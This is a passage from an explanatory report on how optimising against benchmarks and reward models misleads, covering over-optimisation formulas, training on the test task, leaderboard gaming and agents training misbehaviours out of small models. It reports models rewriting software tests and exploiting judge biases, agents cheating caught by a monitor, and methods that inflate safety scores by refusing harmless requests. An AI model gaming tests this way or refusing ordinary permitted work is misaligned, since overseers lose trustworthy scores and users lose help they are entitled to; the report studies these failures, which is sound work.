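The first is for best-of-*n* and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, the original model scores zero, α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how strongly the harm sets in. (The values of α and β differ between the two methods, and the second formula probably fails very close to zero.)

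The peak of the best-of-*n* curve is where its slope, α − 2β*d*, equals zero. That gives *d* = α/2β and a gold score of α²/4β. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so one can also work out how many answers each distance corresponds to:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
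| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, picking the answer the proxy scores highest out of 22,000 gives no better result than picking it out of six. In reinforcement learning, the same reasoning gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

The proxy score does not show when the gold score has passed its peak. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it kept rising roughly linearly with *d*. They chose their gold-score formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

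Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, because the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

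They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. Suppose longer answers were always better among the proxy's training examples. The proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers much longer than any of those examples, at which point extra length no longer helps. Normally distributed noise can't explain such a decline, because under the formula for luck the gold score would always rise with the proxy score.

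Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that a simple score always gives the same value to some very different behaviours. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may get equal marks, and training tends to favour whichever is easier to produce. In the sycophancy project, 5,000 more questions of the same kind would reduce the effect of chance on the score, but the score would still not distinguish an honest model from a contrary one.

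Gao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. The gold model stands in for people but has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that people would notice. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Later evidence supports the general shape better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. There is also no clean rule for how much preference data a team needs to avoid the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount without finding one.

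One of their calculations bears directly on whether to keep a target fixed. Developers can collect fresh human judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. If they do this in *k* equal stages, and if α and β stay the same at each stage and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

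With a single fixed reward model, the gold score would peak at a value of β*d*. At the same distance, four stages would add 1.39β*d*, more than doubling the score. This result depends on assumptions that Gao and colleagues had not tested, and they expect the formula to break down when the stages get too short. The extra term also does not change α, so replacing the reward model would not reduce the part of the problem that comes from noise.

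### Preparing for the type of task

A score can also mislead because of how developers prepare a model for the test. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant of Goodhart's law with a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. If scores on two tests were previously correlated, this training may raise both but make each a worse predictor of the other. Many language-model developers have prepared their models in a comparable way.

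Developers may add question-and-answer material to a model's training data, or choose the data mixture that does best on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, which doesn't require the model to have seen the test questions. They don't regard it as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could prevent it.

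One study compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers split the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to describe in their technical reports training models on material similar to benchmark questions. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored an average of 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap on each benchmark shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

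Two further experiments make it less likely that the extra training hid a real difference. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some of the older models. This produced gaps of 9 and 22 points between models of the same generation, which disappeared when all of them got the training.

In the other experiment, the researchers changed the format of the benchmarks. ARC and HellaSwag normally record which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D and asked the model to pick a letter, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on it fell below one point. Memorising MMLU's questions would not explain the newer models' advantage on ARC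 and HellaSwag, so they seem to have been better at multiple choice.

Whether a higher score is misleading depends on what it is taken to measure. People read MMLU as a measure of knowledge, so a gain that comes from handling lettered options is misleading. On GSM8K, a model that has practised school mathematics does solve more school mathematics problems, so the gain is useful to anyone who needs them solved. But the higher score doesn't show that the newer model learns more from the same computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that this kind of progress since November 2023 was about six times smaller after the adjustment.

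One remedy is to prepare every model equally for the benchmark, which requires suitable training data and access to the models' weights. A team comparing its own methods can do this, but outsiders comparing commercial models usually have neither the data nor the access.

### When somebody is working against the test

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law with a story from colonial India, which may not be true. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and the number of cobras ended up higher than before. In a competition, the attacker who submits random guesses is like the cobra breeders, because the attacker wants a high place on the leaderboard while the organisers want good models.

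The model being trained can also manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Wang and colleagues have since listed several forms of manipulation, including exploiting the biases of a language model that acts as judge and rewriting the software tests meant to check the model's code. In the second case, the score no longer depends on the quality of the code. Statistical methods cannot correct the error, because its size depends on which exploits the model finds rather than on how many cases the benchmark has.

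### How large has the damage been?

The older evidence on adaptive overfitting is reassuring. When Recht and colleagues retested ImageNet models on new images in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Simply selecting models that scored well by luck can't explain a drop that large. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so at 75 per cent accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the top score among 1,000 equally good, independent models would be only about 0.6 points too high. Heavy adaptive overfitting could in principle cause the drop, but it would probably have favoured some models over others and changed the ranking. Koyejo's description of the new images as a fresh and harder draw from the same task fits the results better than overfitting does.

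Kaggle competitions allow a more direct check, because Kaggle keeps part of the test data for a final ranking that participants see only at the end. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the leading submissions did slightly better on this hidden part than on the public part, which is the opposite of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) made the same comparison for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. These results come from people submitting predictions for fixed data sets, mostly before large language models. They show that reusing a test set is often fairly harmless, but provide little evidence about reward models or training on the test task.

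Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the score they liked. Its most extreme example is Meta, which tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high.

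The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's account, arguing that the advantage from private testing was small and would fade as users voted on the released model. They have a good point about luck, since votes cast after a company chooses which model to release can't have influenced that choice. But Singh and colleagues also reported that the large companies received much more of the Arena's data than others did, and that training on such data improved results on prompts of the same kind. New votes would not remove that advantage, because the new prompts would also be of that kind.

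Rankings stay correct when the error is about the same for every model. If two models score 72 and 70, and a harder test takes 12 points off each, they score 60 and 58, in the same order. The drops can also differ, as long as the leader loses less than 2 points more than the other model. Preparation for the test task is more likely to distort rankings because developers do it to different degrees. If a model that would otherwise score 66 gains 7 points from practice with multiple-choice questions, it scores 73 and overtakes an unprepared model that scores 72.

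Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a reversal of this sort among three families of models. On the raw scores, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance on both MMLU and GSM8K. After equal preparation, the three families improved similarly with computing power, and no family was better than the others. Koyejo cites this result as a limit on what the ImageNet retest shows, and adds that reward hacking and saturation (scores bunched too closely to separate the best models) can also disturb a ranking.

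Even when a ranking holds up overall, the order near the top may be unreliable. Blum and Hardt took the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard of their Kaggle contest and compared the first with each of the others on the hidden data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the first. Comparing two methods question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because the luck they share cancels out. On 1,000 questions, with accuracies near 70 per cent and errors correlated at 0.75, the standard error of the difference is about one point, half of what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. Even then, two equally accurate methods would often differ by a point through chance alone.

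## Does optimising against several benchmarks, or adding new ones, prevent this?

A trick that raises the score on one benchmark may not help on another, whereas a real improvement should raise both scores. A team might therefore hope to avoid over-optimisation by using several target benchmarks at once, or by adding more as it learns what the first one missed. Using several seems to help, provided that no single trick can raise the scores on all of them. There is less evidence that adding benchmarks over time helps.

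### Ten failures with several targets each

Chen and colleagues ran probably the most direct test of using several targets. They had AI agents train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. Each kind had three to five target benchmarks, which tested for it in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, check whether a model will help with a harmful request disguised by a machine-generated string of text, a role-play persona or rewording.

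Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the same misbehaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results on a shared leaderboard and try again. The agents knew the names of their target benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They also knew that there was a held-out benchmark, but not which one it was.

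The held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism on different material. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different mechanisms, so a fix for one could fail on the other even if it hadn't overfitted. For sycophancy, the target benchmarks covered factual answers, feedback on users' work and social sycophancy. The held-out benchmark used questions with false presuppositions, in conversations where the user kept pushing back.

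Training can also make a model look safer by damaging it. The scoring program therefore tested every submission on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions). It disqualified a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, this check missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods passed even though they lowered the IFEval score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

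Finally, the researchers audited the best methods with Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing also beat it in almost all the Petri audits, and they kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These are encouraging results for using several targets, but the setting was favourable. The agents worked on models of only 2 to 7 billion parameters, researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. (A monitor caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts, none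 of which became a reported method.)

### Why the agents' score was a geometric mean

A model may start at 40 per cent on one benchmark and 80 on another, so raw gains are hard to combine. Chen and colleagues first converted each score into "headroom closed", the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect one that the method covers:

$$c=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

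A model that starts at 40 per cent and reaches 70 has closed half its headroom. The agents' task was to raise the geometric mean of the shares of headroom closed on their *m* target benchmarks, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_m)^{1/m}$.

Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the headroom on three benchmarks. The arithmetic mean is 0.6, the same as for a method that closes 0.6 on all three, but the geometric mean is 0. That mean is zero whenever any benchmark ends up at or below its starting score, so an agent can't make up for failing to improve on one benchmark by doing better on the easy ones.

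The choice of mean mattered in the sycophancy runs. In one run, where the researchers restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 37.0 per cent of the headroom on feedback about users' work, but only 1.1 per cent on ELEPHANT, the benchmark of social sycophancy. Without the restriction, the best method closed 67.7 and 33.3 per cent respectively. Averaged over these two benchmarks alone, the restricted method's result is 38 per cent of the other's using the arithmetic mean, and 13 per cent using the geometric mean.

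The geometric mean is sensitive to small changes near zero, so a single lucky answer on the hardest benchmark can move a method a long way up the leaderboard. Suppose one of three benchmarks has 200 questions and a baseline of 50 per cent. Each extra correct answer on it closes 1 per cent of the headroom. Going from one extra answer to two, and so from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, raises the geometric mean of all three by 26 per cent, as much as doubling the headroom closed on either of the others.

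In two further runs, the agents tackled ten failures at once on larger models. Several failures had little headroom, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved, and multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved. A method that closes half the headroom on four failures and none on the other six scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as a method that closes a fifth on all ten. Because this score penalises losses less than a plain geometric mean, the researchers also rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse.

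### One target instead of several

To check that using several targets made a difference, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single target. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing, and the model follows them. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on its target. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had not optimised against, the training made the model worse on one (−11.9 per cent of the headroom) and hardly changed it on the other (2.0 per cent).

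They then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 per cent of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24.2 per cent in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2 per cent in the StrongREJECT team. The researchers also tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been optimised for. For all three winners, the average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

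A model can also do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers checked whether models still complied with harmless requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed this check closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom, against 28.6 per cent for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. One method produced a model that complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, well below the 58 per cent needed to pass.

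These experiments are good evidence against relying on one target, though they cover only two of the ten failures, and the prompt-injection result comes from a single run. They don't show how many targets are enough, because nobody tried two. They also don't separate the effect of having more targets from the effect of having more varied ones. The three deception targets were all parts of one benchmark, MASK, and the winning method still improved the model on a different deception benchmark. Varied scenarios may therefore matter more than separately published benchmarks.

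Chen and colleagues recommend optimising against as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will produce general improvements. But covering ten failures with three to five benchmarks each would take 30 to 50 evaluations for every model the agents submit.

### The top half of the leaderboard

Even with several targets, a higher score stopped being a reliable sign of a better method. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods that had passed the capability checks and had a positive score. They picked four from different parts of each ranking and gave each one 100 Petri audits of three turns. Lower ratings are safer:

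| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved the model by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle-ranked method, and the difference was within the margin of error. The bottom-ranked method had a barely positive score but made the model significantly more deceptive than it was without training.

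Chen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. Optimising for the target benchmarks may produce only limited general improvement, so that further gains on them stop affecting the audit. Models this small may not be able to get much safer with half an hour of training. Or the audit rating may keep improving with the logarithm of the target score, so that continued progress looks like a plateau.

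A team should look for different benchmarks if the suite is limiting progress, use larger models or longer training if model capacity is, and carry on if progress is merely slow. The prompt injection rating of 2.1 is near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little to gain. A limit in the benchmarks or the model is more plausible for deception, where a rating of 5.7 left plenty of room for improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that four methods on each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

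### When the held-out benchmark picks the winner

Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to choose which method to test further, so that method's held-out score is slightly too favourable. But they chose only among the top three on the leaderboard, which inflates the score less than choosing among 150, roughly the number that a team of agents scored. On a benchmark of 200 questions, if the methods were equally good, with accuracies near 70 per cent and independent errors, the best of three would score about 2.7 points too high on average, and the best of 150 about 8.6 points too high. Chen and colleagues' main held-out result avoids this selection bias because they reported the held-out score of the leaderboard's top method, whether or not it was the highest.

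Petri was a held-out test in the main study, but it became the target in the later runs on ten failures at once, because one set of audits could cover all ten. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set gave an alignment score of 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Because that set was chosen using the same audit, its score is probably somewhat too high. An unbiased estimate would need another test that wasn't used to choose the set.

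### Replacing the judge as the model changes

In all these runs, the researchers fixed the set of targets at the start, but developers who train models on human preferences often renew the target during training. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the newly trained model's answers after each round, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons, which should make it better at judging the unusual answers that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues had calculated that renewing the reward model would help, but had not tested this.

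*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), reports such a test over four rounds. In each round, a judge model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model being trained had 410 million.

In the first round, the judge's score fell below zero once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. The reward model's scores also came closer to the judge's with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three. Some over-optimisation remained in every setup the researchers tried.

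Reward models did best when they learned from the comparisons of every round so far. Part of the advantage must come from having up to four times as much data. But the fresh comparisons also helped, since the fourth round went much better than the first even when Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant. This is a reason for a team revising its benchmark to add new cases and keep the old ones.

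Results also depended on which model each round of training started from. They improved from round to round when the researchers restarted from the original model each time. When the researchers instead continued from the model that the previous round had over-optimised, it did not recover, and its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A team that corrects its benchmark halfway through a project may therefore also need to go back to an earlier model.

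Wolf and colleagues also tried optimising against several reward models together, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had proposed as a remedy for over-optimisation. In their main experiments, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did no better than using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the best approach. All of these reward models learned from the same judge and started from the same base model, which may be why combining them added so little.

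### Writing new criteria during training

A team can also renew the criteria themselves. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long answers with citations. They scored its answers with rubrics that changed throughout training, in the following way:

1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes an initial rubric, which stays in use throughout.
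2. During training, the model writes several answers to the question.
3. A second language model compares these answers and adds criteria. Some reward a strength that the rubric missed, and others penalise a bad habit, such as copying text word for word from sources to make the citations look accurate.
4. A judge model scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores varied most.

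The researchers tested the model on four separate benchmarks whose criteria people had written or checked. Training on the evolving rubrics gave a modest benefit of up to 2 points in average score over training on the initial rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6 over the full run, and most of this gain probably came from having good rubrics at all rather than from changing them.

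The scores also depended on how the team wrote the first rubric. In a shorter experiment without evolving criteria, training with a single general rubric for all questions barely changed the average score, from 54.7 to 54.8. Rubrics based on a web search raised it to 56.7. That gain came mainly from a test of scientific literature reviews, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. The other three scores changed by less than 2 points, and two of them fell.

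Shao and colleagues also found that a higher score during training did not always mean a better result on the test benchmarks. They were still optimising against the rubric even though it changed, and they could see where its scores were misleading only because they kept the test benchmarks separate.

The rule for deleting criteria also has a drawback. It removes any criterion that every answer satisfies, which makes sense because that criterion no longer separates good answers from bad ones. But it also removes any criterion that every answer fails. If the model has picked up a bad habit that appears in all its answers, they will all fail a new criterion against that habit, and the program will delete it.

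### Adding tasks after the first round

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, by Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), looks at what happens when new tasks arrive after a team has optimised for the old ones. The researchers used hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses a computer's command line. They compared three programs that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions, tools or surrounding code without changing the underlying model, GPT-5.5.

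Each program first had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on those 12 plus 10 new ones. After that, the program had another 200 runs to optimise for all 22. The figures are the percentages of tests passed, with two tests per task:

| Agent | First 12 tasks | All 22, before the second round | All 22, after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
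| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA is the clearest example of a suite of tasks becoming a target. In the first round, it expanded the agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103, adding lessons about particular tasks. These helped on the first 12 tasks, but the agent did slightly worse than the original on the full set of 22. When GEPA then optimised against the new tasks too, it added more lessons, bringing the total to 195 lines, and the score recovered. Nobody tested the final agent on a third set of tasks, so the recovery may only reflect lessons specific to the tasks it was optimised on.

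RELAI-VCL had the highest score at every stage. It rejects any change that makes the agent fail at something it could already do, and Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that this rule also filters out narrow tricks. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the rule on its own. The three programs differed in what they could change as well as in how they handled lost abilities, and RELAI-VCL wasn't tested without the rule. RELAI-VCL is also a product of the company where all three authors work.

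The numbers are also small. Each of the 22 tasks was tested twice, giving 44 results, and GEPA's agent fell below the original by only one result. Subtracting the results on the first 12 tasks gives the results on the 10 new ones, before any program had optimised for them. The original agent passed 10 of these 20 tests, GEPA's passed 7, RELAI-VCL's 13 and Meta Harness's 14. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness, which has no rule against losses, did at least as well as RELAI-VCL, which has one.

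### Does every added benchmark become another target?

A sceptic could say that none of this solves the problem, because a new benchmark also becomes a target as soon as a team optimises against it. The team then has the same problem with a longer list of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues make a related argument in their survey of reward hacking, where they say that models and evaluators that adapt to each other during training often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

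A benchmark does stop being an independent check once it becomes a target, as the objection says, but adding it to the targets can still help. In the jailbreak experiment, agents with a single target found methods that worked on little else, whereas agents with several found methods that also improved the held-out score. The benefit depends on whether one trick can raise all the scores at once.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose each benchmark's score equals the true quality plus two errors, one that all the benchmarks share and one of its own. If the errors are independent, the average score of *m* benchmarks has an error with standard deviation

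$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{m}}.$$

If the shared error is typically 3 points and each benchmark's own error is 4, a single benchmark is typically off by 5 points, the average of four by 3.6, and the average of a hundred by 3.0. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind can't bring the average's typical error below 3 points, and a team that optimises hard enough will find methods that exploit the shared error.

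The runs on ten failures at once show how several benchmarks can share a blind spot. On the model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.02, while the best one that passed all the checks reached 21.61. The higher-scoring submission did better on nine of the ten failures, but it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests, and the researchers rejected it. Of the 73 submissions they rejected in that run, 69 failed the check for excessive refusal. Refusing more could raise nearly all of the ten scores, even though they covered topics as different as deception, self-harm and sexual content.

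The check on refusals helped because it measured something that the trick made worse. Adding an eleventh kind of harmful request would have helped much less. In the imaginary sycophancy project, questions where the user is right would help in the same way, because a model that habitually disagrees would get them wrong. A team choosing its next benchmark can therefore work out the easiest way to raise its existing scores, then look for a test where doing that would lower the score.

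Such a test often works better as a pass mark than as another target, because the original model may already agree with nearly every user who is right, leaving little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks from their targets if the model scored above 90 per cent before training. Benchmarks like these can still serve as pass marks that rule out methods that make the model worse.

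Optimisation will also push results towards the limit of what a pass mark allows. The best submission that passed in the 32-billion-parameter run refused harmless requests slightly more often than the original model did, and only just met the limit. The winner on the larger, 72-billion-parameter model also passed by a tiny margin. The agents had used up nearly all the allowance for measurement noise. A larger set of harmless requests would make that allowance smaller.

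Finding independent benchmarks is hardest when people can't reliably recognise good work. Bowkis and others argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because flawed human judgement lets their errors go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues could use existing benchmarks to check whether a model gave in to a jailbreak, but they cite this argument and warn that their results may not carry over to research whose success is hard to measure, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say.

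Adding benchmarks offers less protection when the same people write and grade all of them and share a mistaken idea of what a good result looks like, because every benchmark will contain that mistake. The scores may then agree closely with one another, which the team could easily take as confirmation. The team also can't add a benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

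## Does it help to hide the tests or keep changing them?

A model's developer often knows of weaknesses that an outside evaluator hasn't thought to test. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer has little reason to work on anything they don't cover. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that treats evaluation as a game, Truong, Wang and colleagues show that hidden tests can give the developer a reason to work on other weaknesses too, but that the effect wears off with repeated use.

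### A game between an evaluator and a developer

The model begins with a set *F* of all the tasks that matter. A task can be a single prompt or a whole data set, and its weight reflects how often people meet it in real use. The evaluator wants a model that does well on the weighted average of all the tasks, but knows only some of them. The developer also knows only some. The two lists may overlap, and some tasks may be on neither. The game has three steps:

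1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score.
2. The developer builds the model that it expects to score highest under those rules.
3. The evaluator runs the chosen tasks and publishes the score.

Suppose four sycophancy tasks matter equally: resisting false claims, giving honest feedback on essays, holding firm under pushback, and agreeing with users who are right. The evaluator has tests for only the first two. If it announces that it will use them, the developer gains nothing from working on the other two tasks.

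Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best result if it leaves something out. Their proof constructs a missing task that matters a great deal and requires a different model, so it doesn't show that every fixed set does harm. For example, if training a model to resist false claims also made it hold firm under pushback, leaving out the pushback test would do little harm.

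This problem can arise without leaked questions or overfitting, because the developer may really improve at the published tasks. Reusable holdouts such as Thresholdout protect only against fitting particular cases, so they don't solve it.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. To maximise its expected score, the developer weights each task by how likely it thinks the evaluator is to test it. A developer that considers all four tasks equally likely will work on all four, although the evaluator could never have tested two of them. Truong and colleagues show that

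$$\text{loss}\le 4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi).$$

The loss is how much worse the developer's model scores than the best possible model on the tasks that matter. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that must move to turn the developer's beliefs, π̃, into the true weights, μ. If the beliefs are exactly right, the loss is zero.

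If the developer guesses that the evaluator has only the first two tests, half the weight is misplaced and the developer has no reason to work on the other two tasks. Hidden tests broaden the developer's work only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test, and they don't help with a task that neither side has thought of.

A hidden test must also count towards the score to discourage narrow methods. Chen and colleagues' agents knew that a held-out benchmark existed, but it didn't affect their leaderboard scores. The benchmark could show afterwards that a method was narrow, but it gave the agents no reason to avoid narrow methods.

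### How repeated use gives the test away

A score based on one random task is very noisy, so a regular leaderboard would use several tasks in each round. The developer sees which tasks come up and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. Let *k* be the number of tasks revealed per round, *t* the number of rounds so far, and |*F*| the number of tasks that matter. In the model, a developer that starts with accurate beliefs gives the record of past tests a share of

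$$\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

in its later beliefs. With 400 tasks and 8 revealed per round, this leakage term is 0.17 after 10 rounds, 0.50 after 50 and 0.80 after 200.

The evaluator can counter this by changing what it tests. In each round it finds a task that the test under-represents, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to that task and similar ones. The developer's older observations then go out of date. At ρ = 0.1 the developer never has more than about ten rounds' worth of current information, or 80 tasks, however long the game lasts. In general it has at most *k*/ρ tasks' worth, and the leakage term levels off at

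$$\frac{k}{\rho|F|+k}.$$

With the same 400 tasks and 8 per round, that is about 0.17. If the evaluator moved only 1 per cent of the weight each round, the term would level off at 0.67.

These figures are normalised upper bounds, and they don't predict how much worse the developer's model will be. For the game without correction, the theorem multiplies the leakage term by 4*B*. No loss can exceed *B*, so the bound guarantees nothing once the term passes 0.25, which in this example happens after 17 rounds.

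The losses in the simulations were far smaller. Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI systems to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their simulated evaluator knew only 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 all relied on the same four skills. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the eight. In the runs plotted over time, the loss stayed at or below about 0.006 per round. In the worst settings of a wider sweep, it averaged roughly 0.04, while overall performance in the one-round simulations ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55. As predicted, the losses kept growing without correction, and with correction they rose and then fell.

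### Noisy scores or leaky tests

An evaluator can slow the leak by revealing fewer tasks, but then the score depends more on which tasks it happens to draw. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of *k* tasks drawn from a large pool has a standard error of 20/√*k* points:

| Tasks revealed per round | Standard error of the score | Leakage term after 200 rounds, no correction | Steady leakage term at ρ = 0.1 |
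| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14 points | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 7 points | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 3.5 points | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Models that face the same draw share much of this noise, so it affects their ranking less than their scores.

Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the *k* that minimises the sum of the score's variance and the steady leakage term. When correction is fast, the best *k* is roughly proportional to the square root of ρ|*F*|, so an evaluator that corrects its test four times as fast can reveal about twice as many tasks. Adding the two terms treats a unit of variance as being as bad as a unit of leakage, which is an arbitrary choice. The formula was also only a rough guide in the simulations, giving about 10 tasks at ρ = 0.01 and 12 at ρ = 0.1, when the best values were 3 and 34. At the faster rate, though, many values did almost equally well.

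### New questions of the old kind

The correction rate ρ includes only changes in what the test covers. An evaluator could replace every question every week and still have a rate of zero. If the imaginary team wrote 500 new factual questions each month, no model could score well by memorising the answers, but the test would still leave out essays and reward contrariness. Adding essays, or questions where the user is right, would change what the test covers.

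Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) argue for tests that a program generates afresh at evaluation time. They point out that scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when someone reorders the answer options or rewords the questions. Fresh generation prevents models from having seen the exact questions. Rossiello and Subramaniam consider the remaining weaknesses of such tests tractable, but missing coverage may not be easy to fix, because the program generates only the kinds of question that its designers thought of, and a developer can learn those kinds.

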